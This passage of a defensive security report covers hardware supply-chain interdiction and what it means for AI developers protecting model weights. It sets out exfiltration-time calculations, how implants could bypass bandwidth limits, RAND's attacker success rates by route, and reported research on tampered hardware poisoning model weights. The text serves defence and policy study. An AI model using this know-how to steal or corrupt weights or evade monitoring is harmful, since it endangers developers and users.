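The best indication of how the search ended is Apple's 2018 statement that it had never found a hardware manipulation in any server. This implies that Apple hadn't confirmed its suspicion by then. The two accounts are compatible, because Apple could have suspected interdiction, inspected its motherboards and found no tampering. It could also have missed something, particularly in firmware.

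People often confuse a third Apple story with these. In February 2017 The Information reported that Apple had stopped buying from Supermicro in 2016 after discovering a possible security problem in at least one server. MacRumors' *Apple Cut Ties With Supplier Super Micro Computer Over Server Security Concerns* (2017) quotes a Supermicro executive whose account suggests that Apple had downloaded bad firmware from a Supermicro site. If so, the problem arose after delivery.

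### How far the skill has spread

Altering a device no longer requires an agency's resources. In 2014, after Der Spiegel published the ANT catalog, the radio security researcher Michael Ossmann and others started the NSA Playset, a project to reproduce the catalog's tools with cheap parts and publicly available designs. FitzPatrick contributed to it. The group demonstrated working equivalents of several entries, including a USB device like the COTTONMOUTH implants and some of the radar bugs. The group's members were specialists, and a spy agency would need smaller, more reliable devices, but the demonstrations showed that the techniques did not depend on secret technology.

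Academic researchers went further and altered a commercial security product, an encrypted Kingston USB drive that the US government had certified for protecting sensitive data. In *Interdiction in Practice* (2016), Pawel Swierczynski, Marc Fyrbiak and colleagues changed the configuration of a chip inside it, without adding any components, so that the drive appeared to work normally but encrypted data very weakly. Someone who later got hold of the drive could recover its contents.

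The experiment covered one model, and the team had to work out in detail how it functioned. A server contains far more parts, but an attacker needs to understand only the one that will hold the implant. If a university team can do this with published methods, any country with a serious intelligence service probably can too.

The rest of the operation is harder to copy. Neither the Playset nor the Kingston experiment involved finding a target's order, diverting it, reproducing the packaging and returning it before anyone noticed. Few countries have the NSA's reach abroad, but many more could interdict equipment that crosses their own territory, because they can open packages at their own ports and airports.

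### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

The best evidence that anyone has secretly put devices into AI servers concerns US law enforcement. In August 2025, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments they thought smugglers might divert. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

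Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters about the practice, and five others in the server supply chain said they were aware of it. The trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from makers such as Dell and Supermicro. But one 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro machines.

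This evidence is stronger than Bloomberg's for the Supermicro chips, although most sources are anonymous in both cases. Smugglers' behavior supports the account. Two China-based resellers said they regularly inspected servers for trackers, and a US court filing quotes a message telling an alleged smuggler to look carefully for a tracker on servers with Nvidia's H200 chips.

In 1985, the US Customs Service intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and installed a tracking device under a search warrant, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed. Agents sometimes need only administrative approval to install a tracker, and they can do so with or without telling the manufacturer. Dell said it was not aware of any such program, and Supermicro declined to discuss it. Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products, according to Nation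 Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025).

Unlike an espionage implant, a tracker can't read a server's memory, copy its data or give anyone control of it. It only has to report its own position, so it can run on its own battery and doesn't need to connect to the server. Hiding one in a chassis is much simpler than installing an implant, which has to work with the machine's electronics or firmware without causing faults.

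The trackers show that someone opened a server, or had it opened, and put an unauthorized object inside before the buyer received it. A person with that much physical access could have installed something else. Reuters could not establish where along the route this happened. An agent may have diverted the shipment, as the NSA did, or installed the tracker before the shipment left the seller. There is no sign that intelligence agencies have used the same access to spy on AI companies.

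The resellers found at least some of the trackers because they knew what to look for and had a strong reason to look. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone, which probably made them easier to find, and nobody outside the government knows how many the resellers missed.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

China has accused the United States of a different kind of tampering. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator was concerned that they would allow remote access or control. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors.

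China published no technical evidence, and no independent researcher has publicly demonstrated a back door in the H20. The allegation is unsupported, although outsiders can't rule it out by examining a chip this complex. Nvidia had an interest in denying it, but also a strong reason not to install a back door, since discovery could have ended its sales in China and alarmed buyers elsewhere. The Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic chips. A back door in the chip's design, even if proven, would not be interdiction.

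Proposals in Washington gave China's complaint some basis. By August 2025, the White House and members of both houses of Congress had proposed that US companies build location verification into their chips, so that authorities could learn when a chip had reached a country where export rules forbid its sale. One bill, the Chip Security Act, had been before Congress since May. But these were still proposals, and nothing in them required Nvidia to have changed the H20.

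Location verification could show roughly where a chip is without letting anyone read its data or switch it off, so it need not be a back door. But the buyer would be running a function that reports to someone else, and might be unable to remove it. Whether the function could do more would depend on its design and on who controlled its software, and a foreign customer would struggle to check either. A flaw in the function could also let other attackers in.

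### Has any AI hardware arrived compromised?

As of early December 2026, no company, government or researcher has publicly confirmed that an AI server, GPU or related component arrived with an espionage implant. Recent news about AI hardware security has instead been about laboratory research, theft and smuggling.

*AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), published in October 2026, reports that hackers could use the hardware beneath major AI models to make chatbots give users faulty and dangerous answers. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), published the same day, reports that compromising any one component could let an attacker change a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Most of the NSA's tools were for stealing data, whereas this kind of attack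 would leave the owner with a model they could no longer rely on. Both articles describe possible attacks and report no actual victim. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) also raises concerns about counterfeit chips and ways around the protections on server firmware.

Thieves have shown that AI equipment is vulnerable during shipping. According to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, they have stolen hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of data center equipment, in some cases by hacking accounts and faking GPS signals. Faked signals could also defeat the transport tracking that Cisco and others rely on. Unlike an interdiction team, a thief keeps the goods, so the buyer soon notices.

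In the industry's biggest recent spying story, The New York Times reported in October 2026 that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese executive linked to Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had passed information to Beijing after becoming close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *AI and spies* (2026) reports that China called the allegation baseless and that Huang resigned in November. Megaspeed is also suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. None of these allegations involves altered hardware.

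The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that AI hardware has been safe. Companies have bought it in very large quantities for only a few years and, as with the NSA's routers, victims may have missed an implant or kept quiet about one. Tampering with smuggled servers is the least likely to be reported publicly, because their owners can't easily complain to the manufacturer or the police. Gerut reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 Supermicro servers allegedly cleared for shipment with forged inspection records, and that 74 of them reached China. Servers like these are also among the easiest to alter, because they may pass through several resellers, some of whom open them to look for trackers and could add an implant while doing so.

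## What does this imply for AI developers buying hardware?

The NSA altered telecom equipment on its way to a buyer, and nothing in its method depended on the equipment being a router. Some state could therefore alter servers that will hold an AI model's weights. The NSA cases are weaker evidence that this is likely, because AI servers differ from the Syrian and Chinese orders in several ways, some of which favor the buyer.

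### How AI servers differ from telecom equipment

#### The value of the target

A leading model's weights are probably worth more to a rival state than the records of one country's telephone company. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's restrictions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most advanced models, assumes for planning purposes that attackers have the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. It does not estimate what any state has spent. A small part of that budget would probably cover an operation like the one in 2013, so the value of the weights raises the risk.

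#### Knowledge of the order

The NSA had to work hard to discover and trace the Chinese order. An attacker could learn of many AI purchases more easily, because companies announce large data centers and often name the chip supplier. The attacker would still need delivery dates and packing details, which companies don't usually announce.

An attacker would find it harder to choose which machine to alter in an AI developer's order. The Syrian company had bought its equipment for a known purpose, but an AI developer can decide after delivery which servers will run its most valuable model. Suppose 500 of 10,000 identical servers will run it and the attacker doesn't know which. Altering one server gives the attacker a 5 percent chance of reaching the model, and a 95 percent chance requires altering 59. If the buyer then inspected 500 servers at random, it would have a 95 percent chance of finding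 at least one altered server, or 78 percent if each inspection had a 50 percent chance of missing an alteration.

This uncertainty lowers the risk for a developer with many interchangeable servers. It doesn't help in a cluster that trains a single model, because almost every server there handles part of the weights. It also helps less if an implant in any server can spread through the network.

#### Shipping and custody

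AI servers often travel in assembled racks, which can weigh more than a ton. A rack is harder to divert and repack unnoticed than a boxed router, and a large buyer can pay for guarded transport. But the equipment may pass from component makers to an assembler, a data center owner and the installers, and someone could tamper with it at each transfer. US authorities reportedly hid trackers inside AI servers, which shows that these machines can be opened before delivery.

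Replacement parts may be the closest match to the telecom cases. A large cluster needs a steady supply of new drives, network cards and power supplies, which can arrive in small packages through ordinary carriers. If a buyer guards the original delivery but not these parts, the parts are easier to intercept.

Many developers rent servers from cloud companies and never take delivery of the hardware. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that copies of the weights of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, are in a large number of ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. Habryka inferred this from the many regions where those companies offer Claude. If the inference is right, an attacker needs to succeed at only one of many sites, and Anthropic depends on the cloud companies' purchasing and delivery checks. Those companies can demand more from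 suppliers than most developers could, which partly offsets the added risk.

#### Components with firmware

An AI server has the firmware of an ordinary server, including the BMC's, plus the firmware of several accelerators and fast network cards, which gives an attacker more places to put an implant. A 2012 page from the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki, which The Intercept reviewed, called network cards "well-positioned to plant malware and exfiltrate information." It also warned that a graphics processor could scan the computer's screen for sensitive information. An AI server's graphics processors work on the model's weights, so a compromised one could do far more damage.

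*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that draws on interviews with 31 experts, recommends that developers who want protection from capable states audit the source code of all their hardware. It calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap." Signed firmware and attestation have made some of these components harder to alter in transit than the NSA's targets were in 2010, but the number of components still raises the risk.

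#### Network isolation

A developer can train a model on an isolated network, which would make a beacon like the Syrian one much less useful. But the servers that run a model for customers need some connection to the outside to send answers.

Isolation lowers the overall risk of theft but makes hardware tampering relatively more attractive, because it closes many of the attacker's other routes. Another 2012 wiki page that The Intercept reviewed listed supply chain attacks first among the threats to air-gapped computers. Isolation can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that run automated tests for leaks.

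An implant's traffic may be hard to notice on a connected network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at AI systems' data volumes.

#### Which state could reach the shipment?

The NSA's record matters most to buyers whom the United States wants to spy on. A Chinese developer that imports American-designed servers through resellers has good reason to worry about interdiction. An American developer is more likely to worry about China, which has easier access to a different part of the supply chain.

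According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, AI data centers depend on some components manufactured in China, which leaves them persistently vulnerable to supply chain attacks. China could tamper with these components at the factory without intercepting a shipment. To alter a finished server on its way from Taiwan to the United States, it would need an agent at an airport, a warehouse or a shipping company. The telecom cases are therefore a poor guide to what an American developer has most reason to fear. Shipping to an unrelated address, for example, would not protect against a part altered before assembly.

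A developer in Europe or the Persian Gulf may have to consider both the United States and China, since it could buy an American server that contains Chinese parts. The risk is greatest for a developer whose own government is the attacker. Nevo and colleagues note that their analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and that companies would find it much harder to protect weights from intelligence services operating against them at home.

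US agencies are banning some foreign-made equipment used in data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, published by the law firm Wiley. Such bans could reduce the risk of factory tampering but would do little about interdiction. In a 2009 estimate quoted by The Intercept, US intelligence agencies doubted that exclusion would be enough even against factory tampering. They wrote that keeping foreign hardware and software out of sensitive networks was "already extremely difficult," and that adversaries could still use front companies and insiders.

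### How long would it take to copy a model?

An implant that gains access to a model's weights still has to send them out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. Dividing this by the speed of the connection gives the minimum time needed to send a complete copy.

A thief may not need a complete copy of a model. RAND advises developers to assume that an attacker will copy only four bits per parameter, because models still perform decently at that precision. It also warns that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of separate "experts", not all of which are used for every request. The table includes these smaller thefts, along with a 256-bit encryption key.

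| Speed | All weights, 8 bits each | All weights, 4 bits each | A quarter of the weights, 4 bits each | One 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes | Under a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 13 years | 3.2 years | 0.03 seconds |

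The danger in the first row is realistic if an implant controls a server's ordinary network connection. Network cards in AI servers can carry hundreds of gigabits per second, so an extra gigabit per second might go unnoticed. The implant would also need access to the model's weights, which the owner may have encrypted. The weights may also be split across several accelerators, in which case an implant in one accelerator might reach only part of the model.

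At 10 kilobits per second, the model would be obsolete long before its weights finished copying. An implant that has to communicate slowly, such as a weak hidden radio or a beacon designed to avoid notice, is much more likely to steal something small, like a decryption key or a password. A key that decrypts the weights is useful if the attacker can get the encrypted file another way, for example from a backup. A password could let the attacker log in to a better-connected machine.

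Nevo and colleagues make a similar point about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as a machine's power use or radio emissions. Many experts thought these attacks were too slow to leak a full set of weights, but they can leak a key.

The implant could also be a foothold for a larger operation, as the Syrian beacon was. In an AI data center, an attacker could use a slow implant to map the network and find a faster way to send data out.

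### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can make a fast connection useless for stealing weights by limiting how much data can leave. Nevo and colleagues define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system should be able to stop. An SL4 system should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, and an SL5 system should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable ones.

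At SL4, RAND recommends a hardware limit on the total data sent over all outgoing network connections, such as 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For the model in the example, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second. Stealing a full copy would take 20 years, but stealing a quarter of the four-bit version would take two and a half. RAND therefore advises calculating the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. The limit would then be 5 gigabytes a year, and stealing the same quarter would take 25 years.

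A physical limit on how fast data can leave works even if every server is compromised, because the data still has to pass through a cable or device that can't exceed that limit. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this for "Weight Enclaves," the isolated parts of a network where a developer keeps its most sensitive models. They describe the limit as a hard cap that applies "even if other mechanisms are bypassed or detection fails."

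A limit also means the buyer has to trust fewer devices. A buyer who can't inspect 10,000 servers may be able to inspect the few devices that control outgoing data, and could buy spares to take apart. Those devices would then be an obvious target for interdiction, so the buyer should take more care over their delivery than over almost anything else.

A radio implant could bypass the limit. Partly for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks that cut the power of signals across a wide range of frequencies by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. They also call for owners to remove or disable all wireless equipment in the protected area.

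A popular chatbot is harder to protect. If it sends customers one million tokens, or fragments of words, per second, at about four bytes each, it needs 32 megabits per second. An attacker who could use that much capacity would copy the full model in about three days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that must leave. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer crosses the boundary.

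Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some called them an extremely useful defense that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be both ineffective and very disruptive. The calculations suggest that a tight limit is practical for an isolated training cluster that rarely has to send anything out, but much less practical for servers that answer millions of customers.

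RAND's most specific figure for SL5 is a limit of 50 gigabytes a month on data leaving a completely isolated network. That is surprisingly loose, since the whole trillion-parameter model could leave in 20 months. However, several people would have to review and approve each transfer, and SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so SL4's stricter limit would still apply to any network connection.

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect secrets that are much smaller than a model. RAND (2026) has extended its framework to these other secrets, which include a developer's training methods. An implant could send 100 megabytes of code through a 13-kilobit-per-second connection in less than a day. The limits also don't prevent sabotage, because an attacker may need to send only a short command inward to damage a server or alter a model.

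### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend

The RAND report's requirements for hardware become much stricter at each level:

- At SL3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders, developers buy from suppliers that they have reviewed, and avoid companies accused of espionage.
- At SL4, they audit the code of all hardware and use confidential computing that also resists physical attacks.
- At SL5, they use only hardware that they developed themselves or that highly reliable sources, such as national security agencies, recommend. They also inspect devices in the isolated network frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and unauthorized additions.

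Nevo and colleagues considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and thought some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft by Thiergart and colleagues focuses on measures that developers must start years in advance.

Under the draft, developers tell chipmakers which security features they need while the chips are still being designed, because nobody can add those features to a finished chip. Purchase contracts extend security requirements to subcontractors. When the accelerators arrive, developers test a sample to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware, produce valid attestations and block the host server from accessing protected memory. Developers also inspect critical components before use and periodically afterward, with methods such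 as X-rays and electrical tests.

These measures are better suited to factory tampering and design flaws than to interdiction. Testing a sample works well for finding a defect that all the accelerators share, but it would probably miss a single altered one. Even if the altered accelerator were tested, it could pass, because the test checks whether its security features work, not whether anything has been added. Much of the draft's supply chain section refers buyers to existing NIST guidance and doesn't specify how many components to inspect.

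It also calls for products that buyers can't yet get, such as accelerators that resist physical attacks and protect their memory without relying on the server's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where feasible, but few companies make accelerators suitable for training the largest models, so a developer that distrusts its supplier may have no good alternative.

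US government bodies are working on less demanding guidance. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a security framework from NIST's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a workshop in July 2026. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published the same month, examines threats and offers basic recommendations. Companies don't have to follow it, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators expect.

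### Should hardware security come first?

Nevo and colleagues estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed by various routes. Their figures are the best available starting point for deciding what to fix first.

| Route | Amateurs | Criminal groups or insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and other deception of staff | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
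| Software flaws that the victim has not fixed, although a fix exists | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading staff | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Services and equipment from suppliers | Up to 20% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

The percentages are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024 about attacks on an ordinary technology company with basic security. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal weights, even if other steps remain.

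The row for services and equipment covers much more than interdiction, so it is not an estimate for interdiction alone. Its examples include the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers compromised widely used software, and a theft of customer data from the retailer Target that began with the company's heating and cooling system. A criminal group could plausibly use a supplier's software to reach a developer, but it would rarely be able to intercept and rebuild a server. The experts also disagreed more about supply chain attacks than about ordinary hacking.

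#### The case for closing easier routes first

Almost any attacker can use phishing, while interdiction requires people on the ground and knowledge of a particular delivery. FitzPatrick told The Intercept that most organizations have plenty of weaknesses an attacker can exploit without touching the supply chain. RAND cites Lapsus$, a loosely organized group that included teenagers and used phishing and similar methods to get sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia and others.

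AI developers have had weaknesses of this kind. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. X-raying servers would be a poor use of money if an attacker could get the same weights from a laptop.

The RAND report supports this order of work. Nevo and colleagues list eight urgent priorities, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and guarding against insiders. None is about checking hardware suppliers or deliveries. The closest priority is confidential computing, which relies on security features in the hardware but isn't a check for tampering.

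This position would be wrong for a developer that had already closed the easier routes of attack and faced a determined state. It would also be wrong if waiting left the developer unable to secure its hardware when it needed to.

#### The case for starting on hardware now

RAND argues that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Excellent defenses against phishing, for example, would not stop someone who had altered a server. As a developer secures its software and isolates its network, a state has more reason to consider tampering with its hardware.

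The strongest reason not to wait for a confirmed attack is how long the defenses take to build. Thiergart and colleagues write that the security features they want in accelerators take years to develop, so a developer that waits may be using insecure hardware for years after the first attack is confirmed. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

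A proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, takes this view further. It calls for a national program to reach SL5 and lists hardware security as the first need, ahead of software, personnel and buildings.

Early spending on hardware security would be a mistake if it used money and staff that the developer needed for basic security. It would also achieve little if a capable state could always recruit an insider, or if inspections couldn't find a well-made implant. Some experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

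#### How far the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about timing. RAND generally recommends that developers put mature protections in place at one level before investing in the next. If they need to reach several levels within a few years, it advises starting on the slowest measures in parallel. Starting early is sensible for hardware because asking a chipmaker for a security feature costs much less than building a shielded data center, and a late request is of no use.

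Limits on outgoing data should appeal to both sides. They slow down theft by a hardware implant, an outside hacker, or a dishonest employee using the network, so a developer doesn't have to decide which is most likely. They can't stop an employee from carrying out a drive, which is one reason for the rules on devices and supervised access at the higher levels.

A developer's own situation matters more than any general ranking. A company that runs a freely available model has no secret weights to protect, though it may still worry about customer data and sabotage. A company with one of the world's most capable models has much more reason to pay for protection against states.

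### What AI developers say they do

AI developers have published much less about hardware supply chains than about software security and access to their models. In a 2025 document on its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI said it already protected its models with "hardware-backed security", physical security and a zero-trust architecture, which doesn't automatically trust anyone already inside the network. "Hardware-backed" could mean anything from security keys for employees to attestation of accelerators, so the document does not show that OpenAI checks deliveries for tampering.

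Anthropic announced preliminary limits on the outgoing bandwidth of the systems that hold its model weights in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company did not design ASL-3 to stop state programs that specifically target it, such as one that intercepted its hardware shipments. The bandwidth limits could still reduce the damage from an implant, depending on how low Anthropic has set them.

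In a reply to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an Anthropic representative wrote that the company extends ASL-3 protections to everywhere it deploys its models, including cloud companies' data centers, but would not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that Google, Microsoft or Amazon could not extract the weights even with the support of their own senior executives. The exchange did not cover how the cloud companies buy, transport or inspect their servers.

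Both developers have contributed to plans for stronger hardware security. In their draft's acknowledgments, Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, who holds the top security post at OpenAI; and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director who had earlier run TAO. They note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole draft, so the names are not evidence that either company has adopted it. Testing samples of accelerators, X-raying components and shielding racks are still proposals in the draft, which aims to let developers activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

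Cloud companies have made more concrete progress on the hardware itself. Microsoft and Google helped design Caliptra, an open root of trust for data center chips. A developer that rents servers can ask its cloud company which components use such protections, who handles replacement parts, and whether anyone checks a new machine's firmware before it joins the network.
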